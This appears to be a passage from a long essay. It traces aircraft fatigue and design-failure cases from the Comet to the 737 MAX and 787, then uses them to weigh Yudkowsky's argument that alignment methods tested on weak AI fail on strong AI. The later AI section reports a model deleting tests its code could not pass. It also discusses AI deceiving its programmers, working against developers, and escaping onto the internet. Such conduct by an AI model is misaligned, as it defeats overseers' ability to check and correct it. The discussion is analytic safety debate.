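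That left little chance of finding the broken chord. The aircraft averaged 3.8 hours per flight with Dan-Air, so 100 flights took about 380 hours, while Boeing recommended the relevant check every 1,800. Even if inspectors always spotted a broken chord, there was only about a one in five chance that a check would fall within that period. The aircraft's last such check was 176 flights before the crash, when the chord had probably cracked but not yet broken. Dan-Air's schedule also included a more thorough internal inspection, but only for a quarter of the fleet every 14,000 hours, so an aircraft could go its whole life without one.

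Inspectors found cracks in the rear spars of 38 of the 521 aircraft with the same tailplane as the Lusaka aircraft. The FAA ordered a first visual inspection within four days of the crash. It later required repeat inspections every 375 flights, an interval in which a crack growing as fast as the one in the Lusaka aircraft would lengthen by 3 mm. In 1979 it also required a fourth spar chord.

The general rule changed on 1 December 1978, when Amendment 45 to section 25.571 of the Federal Aviation Regulations brought damage tolerance into civil certification. Makers of new airliners now had to calculate how cracks would grow and use the result to schedule inspections. The Lusaka accident hastened the change, but the FAA was discussing it before the accident, and the amendment came out two months before Wilkinson submitted his report. The regulation also set a minimum strength for a damaged cabin.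 In the version that the FAA (2022) reproduces as Amendment 54, the cabin had to hold 1.1 times its normal pressure difference, plus the expected aerodynamic pressures outside. Makers could still use a safe life where damage tolerance was impractical, as it usually is for landing gear.

### Aloha, 1988: many small cracks

An inspection programme designed to find one growing crack can miss a row of small ones. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines had just levelled at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore off. *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that 95 people were on board. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed on Maui with everyone else alive.

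The Aloha 737 had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours. Flight Safety Australia's *Explosive decompression of flight 243* (2016) gives the type's design life as 75,000 flights. Many of the Aloha flights were too short for the cabin to reach full pressure, so the equivalent number of full pressure cycles was well below 89,680.

Boeing had both glued and riveted the overlapping skin panels of early 737s, intending the glue to carry the pressure load. The glue set at room temperature and was difficult to apply well. Where it failed, moisture got in, corrosion spread, and the rivets had to carry the load. The conical recesses for the rivet heads went right through the upper skin and left a knife edge, the same detail that Swift found at the bolt hole on G-ALYP. Cracks then started at many neighbouring rivets. They were short and hard to see, then quickly joined into one long crack.

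Regulators had already extended damage tolerance to older aircraft types through a programme of special inspections, due to take effect for the 737 by November 1985. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains that the programme left out the thin fuselage skin because engineers classed the damage they expected there as obvious. They thought a crack would turn at the tear straps, which are bands bonded inside the skin, and open a flap that let the air out safely. Several tests and years of service seemed to confirm this, but those cases involved a crack that met sound straps. On the Aloha aircraft, the straps had also come unbonded, and there was a line of cracks ahead of the tear.

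People disagree about how far anyone could have foreseen the Aloha accident. John Downer used it to argue that some technical failures cannot be foreseen, and the failure of the flap to open safely gives him some support. Other evidence suggests that people knew about the danger but underrated it. Operators had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing dropped the glued design in 1972. In 1987 Swift discussed the danger of many cracks at one joint, and the FAA ordered inspections of two joints. Cracks had also appeared at other joints, which Boeing wanted inspected, and the Aloha skin failed at one of the joints the FAA had left out. A passenger had noticed a crack as she boarded but told nobody.

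The NTSB found that the probable cause was Aloha's failure to detect the damage. The airline had split its major inspection into 52 overnight packages and scheduled it by flying hours, although fatigue in a cabin builds up with each flight. But after the accident the FAA received reports of cracks from throughout the 737 fleet, so poor maintenance at one airline cannot be the whole explanation.

The NTSB asked for fatigue tests of every new jet airliner to at least twice its planned life. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), issued on 31 March as Amendment 25-96, partly met this request by requiring "sufficient" evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's design service goal. It also required makers to schedule the first inspections of some structures based on how a likely manufacturing defect would grow. Makers could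 no longer rely on tests of an earlier model, as Boeing had for the 707's tail.

### The present rule

In November 2010 the FAA limited how long an airliner may rely on the evidence behind its maintenance programme. The trade publication AIN's *FAA issues final transport category fatigue rule* (2010) reported that makers of new types must state this limit of validity, and that the rule also covers existing airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 75,000 lb. The maker must justify the limit with full-scale tests that show when widespread cracking begins. Flying an airliner beyond the limit requires an extended limit, which is covered separately in section 26.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continued Airworthiness and Safety Improvements for Transport Category Airplanes*.

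Wanhill and colleagues consider the limit of validity effectively equivalent to a safe life. Airlines and makers had long argued that a well-inspected fail-safe aircraft needed no fixed retirement age, but Wilkinson thought the Lusaka crash had weakened their case. The rules now combine the methods. Designers assume cracks exist, inspectors look for them on a calculated schedule, and the whole programme expires after a set number of flights or hours.

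The main requirement is still section 25.571 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*. Makers must show that they will avoid catastrophic failure from fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects or accidental damage "throughout the operational life of the airplane". That wording would cover both the F-111's flaw and Aloha's corrosion. The FAA lists its compliance guidance, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), as active.

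Many light aircraft, some helicopters and some military fleets still rely on a safe life alone, which has the weakness that the F-111 exposed. In November 1990 an Australian Air Force MB-326H jet trainer lost a wing after 1,904 flights on its rebuilt structure, about 70 per cent of its safe life. The crack had started at a badly drilled bolt hole. When engineers took other wings apart, they also found cracks growing from normally made holes, and had to halve the safe life. Applying their first estimate would have cut the airworthy fleet from 69 aircraft to 11, so the air force bought thirty new sets of wings.

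### Later failures, but not steadily fewer deaths

Among the airliner accidents that changed these rules, deaths fell from 56 in the two Comet crashes to six in the 707 crash at Lusaka and one on Aloha's 737. Much of that decline was luck. The Lusaka aircraft was carrying freight when it crashed, but it had carried passengers until March 1976, when the crack was already growing. Wanhill and colleagues attribute the survival of the Aloha aircraft to "great good fortune" and the skill of its crew.

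The series also leaves out two of the worst fatigue accidents, both of which began with bad repairs. In August 1985 the rear pressure bulkhead of a Japan Airlines 747 failed, several years after mechanics had repaired it incorrectly. The aircraft lost most of its fin and all its hydraulic fluid, and 520 people died. In May 2002 a China Airlines 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait, killing 225, after cracks spread from scratches under a 22-year-old repair. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) required manufacturers to give airlines the data needed to assess repairs for crack growth.

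The airliners in the later accidents failed after far more flights. The Comets had made 900 and 1,290, the 707 nearly 17,000 and the 737 almost 90,000. Better design against fatigue probably explains some of the increase. But these are a few famous accidents that engineers remember because they changed the rules, so they cannot be used to measure a trend.

The later accidents had smaller causes than the Comet's move into a new operating regime, with a much larger pressure difference across its cabin walls than its rivals had. At Lusaka the cause was a stiffer sheet of metal on an enlarged tail, and in the Aloha accident it was glue that aged badly on an aircraft in daily use. In both cases, engineers relied on tests that had been sound for an earlier model or a younger aircraft. The 1956 rule was already based on the principle that a test must represent the structure that flies, but it applied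 only to British pressure cabins, and American regulators did not require full-scale fatigue evidence for new types until 1998.

Inspections can also be slow to reach aircraft already in service. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines mechanic working near the lower fuselage of a Boeing 727 happened to notice two cracks. They were the visible ends of a single 20-inch crack, formed when small cracks at neighbouring fasteners joined. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than its design goal of 60,000. Boeing had published an inspection for that area in 1993, and the FAA had made it compulsory in June 1998, but this aircraft still had more than 3,000 flights left before its deadline.

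## Other large steps in aircraft design: which ones surprised their designers

A study of how often large steps in aircraft design go wrong has to include designs that nobody remembers as disasters, as well as those, like the Comet, whose accidents changed the rules. It also has to cover each design's early years, when a hidden fault would be most likely to appear.

### The Electra and its wobbling propellers

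The Lockheed L-188 Electra, an American airliner certified in August 1958, looked conventional, but it had turboprops, gas turbines that drive propellers. Each engine gave about 5,000 horsepower and turned a larger, broader propeller than earlier airliners had. American rules did not yet cover turbine airliners, so a government team wrote special conditions for them. According to the World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma*, the aircraft went through 60,000 hours of wind tunnel tests. But the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961) records that an Electra lost its left wing over Texas on 29 September 1959, killing all 34 people on board. On 17 March 1960 another lost its right wing over Indiana, killing 63.

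The cause was a motion called whirl mode. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so it moves at right angles to any force on it. If a gust tips the propeller upward, the engine mount pushes it back down, and the propeller swings to the left. The mount resists that movement too, which sends the propeller down, then right, then up again. The hub therefore travels in a circle, opposite to the propeller's spin. On an undamaged aircraft, the circle quickly shrinks to nothing.

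The official investigation of the second crash, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961), gives the figures needed to see why a damaged mount was so dangerous. With a sound mount the propeller circled about five times a second. The wing's own rate of twisting was about 3.5 times a second, too far from five for the two motions to reinforce each other. A spring's natural frequency varies with the square root of its stiffness, and the sound mount had a stiffness of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian, so roughly

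frequency = 5 × √(stiffness ÷ 15.9 million)

At a stiffness of 8 million, the result is 3.5. A mount that had lost half its stiffness would let the propeller circle at the wing's natural twisting frequency. This estimate is crude because the propeller's spin and the airflow also affect the frequency, but it agrees with the tests. With an undamaged mount, whirl mode could not make the wing oscillate below 120 per cent of the design dive speed. With a stiffness below 8 million, it could do so at cruising speed and become catastrophic within 20 to 40 seconds.

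Lockheed's original flutter tests were accurate for an intact aircraft, but nobody tested one with a weakened mount until engineers from Lockheed and NASA did so on a model after the second crash. In the first vibration survey, engineers fitted instruments only to the inboard propellers, because experience with older aircraft suggested that these were more critical. A later survey found that the outboard propellers were under more stress, and that the stress was too high. The whirling that destroyed the wings also came from the outboard engines.

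Accounts differ on what had damaged the mounts. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* blames hard landings. Pilots of older airliners cut the power well above the runway and glided down. In an Electra, this reduced the airflow over the wing and made the big propellers act as brakes, so the aircraft dropped. A hard landing could break the upper engine mount without making the engine droop, so mechanics walking round the aircraft would not notice. The Civil Aeronautics Board, however, found no positive evidence that the mounts were damaged before the final flight, and passengers disagreed about whether the last landing at Chicago had been hard. The board concluded that whirl mode had destroyed the wing, but that the events leading up to it were "not established".

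*Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, Reed's NASA review from the 1960s, says that Taylor and Browne found whirl flutter by analysis in 1938 and that engineers "rediscovered" it in 1960. The mechanism had therefore already been described, but few designers can have known of it, and it was not suspected in the Electra. Since October 1964, American rules have required makers to allow for whirl mode and for broken engine mounts.

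### Deep stall, found by test pilots

In the early 1960s, several makers put jet engines at the back of the fuselage and moved the tailplane to the top of the fin, forming a T-shaped tail. The British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven had this layout. Pilots recover from a stall by using the elevators on the tailplane to push the nose down. SKYbrary's *Deep Stall* (2025) defines a deep stall as one in which the elevators lose much or all of their effect. This happens because disturbed air from the stalled wing flows over the high tail. The aircraft then sinks, level and out of control.

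On 22 October 1963 the One-Eleven prototype took off for stall tests with its weight as far back as its clearance then allowed, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. It entered a deep stall and crashed, killing all seven crew. The aircraft had flown for 81 hours. *One-Eleven crashes*, a thread on a pilots' forum, lists the remedies: powered elevators, a reshaped front edge to the wing and a stick pusher, which forces the controls forward before the wing can stall.

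The makers were looking for bad stall behaviour but were surprised that recovery was impossible. A Gloster Javelin, a British fighter with a T-tail, had crashed in a deep stall in 1953, so this too was a known mechanism that designers underrated in a new setting. Unlike with the Comet and the Electra, the One-Eleven's fault appeared before the aircraft carried passengers. The British Aircraft Corporation shared what it had learned, and Douglas enlarged the tailplane of its DC-9 before that aircraft flew.

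*The Deep Stall of Sailplanes* reports that high-performance gliders later crashed in Australia, probably from the same cause, after people had "conveniently forgotten" a problem they thought was solved.

### The 737 MAX: trouble in a small step

Boeing presented the 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017, as a modest update of an aircraft that airlines had flown since 1968. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was very high, the engines added lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which made the controls feel lighter than certification rules allowed. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which turned the tailplane to push the nose down in those conditions.

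MCAS read the nose angle from one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading made it repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air aircraft until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, killing 157.

During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tailplane in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In its safety assessment, the company assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within about four seconds. Its simulator tests did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and in 2015 an engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

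Engineers have long known that a sensor can fail and that a runaway tailplane is dangerous, so the mechanism behind the 737 MAX crashes was familiar. Boeing's assessment, like de Havilland's test, was misleading because it left out conditions that mattered in service. The 737 MAX is the clearest case here of a failure that people inside the company could have prevented with what they already knew, and it does not fit well with the expectation that trouble comes from large steps.

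### Four larger steps

The Boeing 747 entered service in January 1970 with about two and a half times the capacity of the 707. It was the first airliner with high-bypass engines, in which most of the air goes round the engine's core. Boeing built in redundancy, with four hydraulic systems and four main landing gear legs. In testing, thrust bent the engine casings into an oval and the turbine blades rubbed against them, which delayed deliveries but did not cause a crash. The first fatal crash came in November 1974 at Nairobi, where 59 people died because the flaps on the front of the wing had not extended and the crew had no warning. Two other crews had made the same mistake but recovered. In the 1980s inspectors also found cracked frames in the 747's nose, where the cabin is not round and so flexes under pressure. The rules written after the Comet and Lusaka crashes are meant to ensure that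 such cracks are found in time, as these were.

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976. Friction with the air heated its skin to around 100 degrees Celsius on each flight. Its makers flew it for more than 5,000 hours before service, and the RAE heated, cooled and loaded a complete airframe to check for fatigue, and the airframe held. On 25 July 2000, after 24 years of service, a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal, a tyre burst, and a piece of rubber struck the wing and caused a fuel tank to rupture. The crash killed 113 people. It was connected to the design, because Concorde's slender wing needed a very high take-off speed, which strained the tyres. There had also been ample warning. French investigators counted 57 earlier tyre failures, six of which had led to pierced tanks, and the NTSB had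 written to the French authorities with its concerns in 1981.

Concorde's long record without a fatal crash is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because so few were flying. The fleet made fewer than 100,000 flights in 27 years, a number the world's 737s now reach in a few days. If the chance of a fatal crash on each flight is p, the chance of none in n flights is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is 3. A type that has flown 50,000 times without a fatal crash could therefore have a fatal crash rate as high as 60 per million flights, far worse than any airline would accept today.

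In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Concorde had an early form of this system, with a mechanical backup. NASA flew a fighter with digital controls from 1972, and the Airbus A320, which entered service in April 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. Its computers blocked commands that would stall the aircraft. Airbus used different computers with separately written software so that one programming error could not disable all of them.

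The A320 had three fatal crashes in under four years, at Habsheim, Bangalore and Strasbourg, that killed 182 people in total. Official investigators did not attribute any of them to a failure of the electrical controls, though the captain at Habsheim disputed this about his own crash. At Strasbourg, the crew probably meant to set a descent of 3.3 degrees but set 3,300 feet a minute instead, because the same knob set both. Two researchers, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, had warned in 1980 that automating the cockpit would replace some human errors with others. The A320's flight controls worked as designed, but its new cockpit caused a kind of mistake that the tests had not exposed.

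The Boeing 787, in service since October 2011, has a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon fibre composite. Boeing pressurised and loaded a test airframe for 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the planned life. Static tests in 2009 revealed a weakness where the wing joins the body, and Boeing corrected it before the first flight. No crash has yet been traced to the composite structure. In June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, and the preliminary report recorded that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off.

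The 787's early surprise was in its lithium-ion batteries. In January 2013 one caught fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another overheated in flight over Japan. Nobody died. Boeing had expected smoke from a battery less than once in ten million flying hours, but the fleet had two such events in about 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times as often. In a test, the battery's makers had driven a nail into one cell, which smoked without setting off the cells around it. In service the surrounding cells did catch fire, so this was the Comet's third kind of surprise, a test that made the design look safer than it was. According to a study summarised in the University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing's 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026), Boeing also compromised safety by having outside suppliers make so much of the aircraft.

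| Aircraft | In airline service | First fatal accident in service | Interval | Connection with what was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet 1 | May 1952 | March 1953 | 10 months | Wing stalled on take-off; cabin fatigue followed in 1954 |
| Electra | January 1959 | February 1959 | 3 weeks | Crew new to the type flew too low; whirl mode followed in September |
| 747 | January 1970 | November 1974 | nearly 5 years | Little |
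| Concorde | January 1976 | July 2000 | 24½ years | High take-off speed strained the tyres |
| A320 | April 1988 | June 1988 | 2 months | Disputed |
| 787 | October 2011 | June 2025 | 13½ years | None known |
| 737 MAX | May 2017 | October 2018 | 17 months | Direct |

### Downer: reasonable beliefs that prove false

John Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, which he developed from the Aloha Airlines accident in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), is one explanation of such surprises. An epistemic accident happens because engineers held a false belief that they had good reason to hold. Downer's *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) argues that an unlimited number of factors might affect how a machine behaves, and a test can reproduce only some of them. Engineers use their theories to choose which ones, so a mistake in a theory can enter both the design and the test meant to check it. He suggests that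 this happened at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the same assumption about earthquakes shaped the sea defences and the models that regulators used to assess them. Similarly, de Havilland's belief that a cabin able to withstand twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service shaped both the Comet's design and its testing.

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults combine by chance in a complicated system. Normal accidents seldom recur, but an epistemic accident probably will until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind it, because every machine of the type shares the flaw. That fits the Comet, the Electra and the 737 MAX, each of which crashed twice from the same flaw. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative designs, and he argues that airliner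 makers were slow to adopt composites because they were reluctant to give up decades of knowledge about aluminium. Perrow, however, thought new materials had helped make aircraft safer, and the 787's structural record so far supports his view.

Downer's 2024 book, *Rational Accidents*, addresses the opposite puzzle of why airliners fail so rarely. According to Penguin Random House's summary, he argues that the near-perfect reliability people demand of dangerous technologies should be impossible to achieve, yet he considers civil aviation a remarkable success. He attributes much of that success to manufacturers changing designs slowly and learning from a long record of crashes. The same reasoning made him unusually worried when a panel fell off a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes the failure to a simple,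 preventable error, which Downer regards as an anomaly in modern aviation.

The weakness of the theory is that "good reason" is hard to judge afterwards. Downer counts the failures of the DC-10's cargo door as epistemic accidents. A door opened in flight in June 1972, and within weeks Dan Applegate, an engineer at the company that made the doors, wrote that more would open and that aircraft would be lost. In March 1974 a DC-10 crashed near Paris after its door opened, killing 346 people. The first failure might fit Downer's category, but the second doesn't, because Applegate had predicted it. The Electra is also a doubtful example, given the analysis of 1938. Downer concedes that any single example is open to dispute and that companies could misuse the idea to escape blame. He thinks the argument stands on logic alone, since all engineering knowledge is uncertain. That logic shows that some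 epistemic accidents must happen, but not how many or in which designs.

### Sibly, Walker and Petroski: failure after long success

The engineers P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker (1977) noticed a pattern in bridges. Major collapses had come about thirty years apart, and each involved a different type of bridge:

| Bridge | Year | What the designers had underrated | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
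| Dee, England | 1847 | Instability of long iron girders | |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | Wind | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | The bridge's own weight | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Oscillation in wind | 33 |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Buckling of thin steel plates | 30 |

They argued that the first engineers to use a new type of bridge leave generous margins because they know they don't understand it well. Later engineers see that it works, so they lengthen the span and use less material. Eventually an effect that hardly mattered in small bridges breaks a large one. Henry Petroski, an American engineer who made the pattern widely known, suggested that thirty years is about one professional generation, long enough for the people who understood the original limits to retire. He expected another failure around 2000. In June 2000, London's Millennium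 Bridge swayed so much under pedestrians that its owners closed it after two days, though it did not collapse.

Downer expects false beliefs to do the most damage when a design is new, while Sibly and Walker expect this when it is old and familiar. The Comet and the Electra fit Downer's theory better, since both failed within two years of entering service. The 707's enlarged tail and the 737 MAX fit Sibly and Walker's, because in each case Boeing stretched a trusted design and made a change without fully checking its effects. Both theories could be right about different accidents, but then engineers could not use either one to tell whether a particular step is dangerous.

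The thirty-year pattern is also weaker than it looks. Sibly and Walker chose five dates from a long list of bridge failures that also includes the Ashtabula bridge in Ohio in 1876, the second collapse at Quebec in 1916 and the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967. A different selection would give different gaps. They also did not count the bridge types whose spans engineers lengthened for decades without a disaster. The longest suspension bridge span is now more than 50% longer than the longest in 1940, when Tacoma Narrows fell.

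### Cases chosen because they failed

Leaving out the 737 MAX as a small step, there are seven large steps: the Comet, the Electra, the T-tailed jets, the 747, Concorde, fly-by-wire and the 787. The first three each had an early disaster caused by something new. These seven are not a random sample, because people remember aircraft for being first or for crashing. Even if they were random, three failures would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 10 to 82 per cent. The same selection problem affects any argument built on the Comet, including the one that safety methods tested on weaker AI systems will fail on stronger ones.

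The count also depends on who classifies the cases. Someone who blames the A320's cockpit for its early crashes and considers the 787's battery failures a near-disaster would count five out of seven.

All three clear failures happened by 1963, while the four other aircraft entered service from 1970 onwards. The later designers had better methods of calculation, more thorough tests and rules written in response to the earlier crashes. With so few cases, the effect of the step's size cannot be separated from the effect of its period. A fairer study would list every new airliner since 1945, rate how far each departed from its predecessors using only documents written before it entered service, and then look up the accidents. Neither Downer nor Sibly and Walker did this.

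## The argument that safety methods tested on weaker AI will fail on stronger AI

Writers who expect safety methods to fail on stronger AI seldom argue from a count of past technologies. They give reasons why tests on weak systems can't settle how strong ones will behave. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It has four premises:

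1. Developers work out and test their alignment methods on AI systems too weak to do great harm.
2. Much more capable systems work in a different operating regime.
3. Some failures appear only in that regime.
4. The first such failure may be irreversible, so developers could not learn from it.

If all four premises hold, success on weaker systems does not show that the methods will work on stronger ones, and developers may get no second chance. Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that the methods will almost certainly fail. Much of the dispute is about whether the premises support his conclusion.

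The Comet fits premises 1 to 3 fairly well. De Havilland's methods came from airliners whose cabins worked at about two thirds of the Comet's pressure, and Withey found that cracks in Comet skin grew with the fifth power of the stress. At the older pressure, the same cabin would have had two thirds of the stress, so a crack would have taken about 7.6 times as many flights to grow (1.5 to the fifth power). G-ALYP, which burst after 1,290 flights, would have lasted about 9,800, close to the life de Havilland wanted. The same failure would still have happened at the older pressure, but so late in an aircraft's life that few aircraft would have reached it, so premise 3 can be true without any new mechanism. Premise 4 does not fit the Comet, because engineers found the cause and built a safer aircraft.

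### Yudkowsky's list and Soares's essay

Yudkowsky published a list of what he calls "lethalities" in June 2022, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* reproduces it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if its values were imperfect, but he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

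Premise 1 follows from the way developers train AI. They let a system act, score the results, and adjust the system so that it scores better. They cannot do this with acts that would kill them, so they have to train the system while it is what Yudkowsky calls "passively safe", meaning too weak to do serious harm even if its aims are wrong. The good behaviour it learns in training must then carry over to conditions in which it could do such harm.

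He supports premise 2 by arguing that a more capable system has options a weaker one lacks. It might get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients for a weapon, or build something smarter than itself on computers it has broken into. While a system lacks these options, developers can't observe whether it would use them.

For premise 3, MIRI's version of the list gives the example of a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Yudkowsky guesses, in admitted ignorance, that this problem falls halfway along the order in which alignment problems appear as systems improve. If so, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after some system had started deceiving its programmers. If deception came near the end of the order, few problems would follow it.

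Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they foresee every problem that will matter, make each one appear in a weak system, and find solutions that still work in strong ones. De Havilland's experience shows how hard the last step can be. By the summer of 1953 the company had foreseen fatigue in the cabin and produced a fatigue crack at a window corner on a test rig, but it still drew the wrong conclusion about the aircraft in service.

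The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard problems, but that after a large enough disaster "we can no longer update" on the error. He also thinks time is limited, because within about two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A developer that stops at a safe level would then only leave the dangerous step to somebody else.

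Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, added a reason for premise 3 in a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", arguing that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants. The reasoning they evolved also works on problems far from the savannah, such as sending people to the Moon, but the aim of leaving descendants did not carry over as well, as the use of contraception shows. Acting on a wrong belief tends to cause trouble, so people's skills improve across many subjects, but nothing corrects a wrong aim in the same way. An AI system's abilities might therefore spread quickly into new areas while its good behaviour stays tied to the situations in which it was trained.

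Evolution is a single example, and it differs from AI development because it had no mechanism for detecting that humans were drifting from its "aim" and correcting the process, whereas developers can examine each model and change how they train the next. This incremental approach makes a technology safe by fixing the failures of each version before building the next. Soares's argument still matters for large capability jumps, which take a system outside the conditions in which developers tested their safety methods, because there may be no intermediate version to examine.

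### Space probes, reactors and a broken fan blade

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into the time before a system could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period but need them to work in the second. The book illustrates the difficulty with space probes, which no mechanic can reach after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run away faster than their operators can respond; and computer security, where attackers search for the rare inputs that designers overlooked.

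A nuclear reactor can become uncontrollable with little warning. When uranium atoms split, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come out late, by up to a minute or so. A reactor that needs these late neutrons to sustain its reaction changes power slowly enough for operators to control it. If it can sustain the reaction without them, its power can multiply in a fraction of a second, as probably happened at Chernobyl in 1986. Physicists knew about this limit before they built large reactors, so they could design for it, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

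In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that greatly exceeds people in every capacity. His first example is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. After six years its battery began to weaken. The designers had planned for faults that no technician could fix in person, and controllers could send the lander new software. In November 1982 they sent instructions meant to help the battery, but these overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and the controllers never heard from it again.

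Viking 1 supports Yudkowsky's claim that an attempt to correct a machine can destroy the means of correcting it. But the Viking program also shows that engineers can succeed at the first attempt, since both landers touched down safely and outlasted the 90 days NASA had planned for. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes manage this when they have strong theories and reliable tools, but argue that AI researchers have neither.

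Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint with an aviation example in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a page on the book's website. The page quotes the American report on a 2018 accident in which a jet engine's fan blade broke from a fatigue crack after 32,636 cycles. Investigators compared the blade with those from an earlier accident, which had failed or cracked by 38,152 cycles, and with 15 others that had averaged about 33,000 cycles when inspectors found them cracked. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which they accuse of offering reassurance instead of engineering.

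The same page cites NASA's limit of a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a launch. Testing alone could not show that NASA meets this limit. By the formula applied to Concorde's record, NASA would need about 3 × 270, or 810, crewed flights without a death to be 95 per cent confident, which is more than all countries together have flown. NASA therefore has to rely largely on calculations about parts it understands. Physicists on the Manhattan Project also relied on calculation when they feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above three in a million, and his colleagues could work it out because they knew the physical laws. A first attempt therefore need not be a gamble if someone can calculate the result beforehand.

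No prominent writer on alignment appears to have argued from the Comet by name. The aviation comparison quoted by Astral Codex Ten and the fan blade example come close, but in both, metal fatigue is a danger that engineers have learned to manage. The Comet could support either side of the debate, since the first tests misled engineers and the later investigation found the cause.

### Is the dangerous regime different in the ways that matter?

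MIRI staff published *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, on the forum LessWrong in 2025. In the comments, Yudkowsky argued about premise 2 with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI safely even when its aims may be wrong.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine raising a dragon in a city. However much experience the owners gain while the dragon is small and weak, they must apply it correctly the first time the dragon is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city. He thinks this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

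Shlegeris agreed that no plan avoids all risk here, but he thought Yudkowsky was making the much stronger claim that experience with weaker AI would probably not carry over to stronger AI. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences between the two places don't affect how it runs. To show that a safety method will fail, someone has to say which feature of the new conditions will break it. With hindsight this is easy to do for the Comet, whose higher working pressure made it unsafe to rely on a strength test to rule out fatigue.

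Shlegeris would, however, worry about an AI system that was working against its developers, because they might not notice a problem until the system was strong enough to succeed. Its good record while weak would be poor evidence of what it would do when strong. If the system is not working against them, he sees much less reason to expect trouble at the moment it becomes able to take over. He therefore wants developers to learn how to prevent such hostility in weaker systems, and he doubts that the methods would suddenly stop working at that level of capability.

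Yudkowsky replied that the methods were already failing, because one model was deleting tests that its code could not pass. Shlegeris thought this answered a different question. If developers had repeatedly fixed such behaviour while capabilities grew slowly, until AI could replace AI researchers, he would expect the fixes to keep working through roughly another tenfold increase in effective computing power. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will ever be in that position, and this is more a judgement about companies' behaviour than about how AI works.

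In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. He accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. In 2026, some readers still thought critics were misstating Yudkowsky's position. One suggested in the comments on *Irretrievability* that the real question was "how the numbers compare", not whether it is possible to learn from weaker systems.

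In the exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky supposed that two dozen things change between the regime in which people survive failures and the regime in which they don't. Developers see early signs of twelve and imagine six more in advance, which leaves six that nobody expected. If the unexpected changes make a third of the safety measures fail, he thinks everyone dies. Whether that follows depends on how the measures fit together. In the table, each measure has a two-in-three chance of working, independently of the others.

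| Number of measures | Chance of safety if every measure must work | Chance of safety if one working measure is enough |
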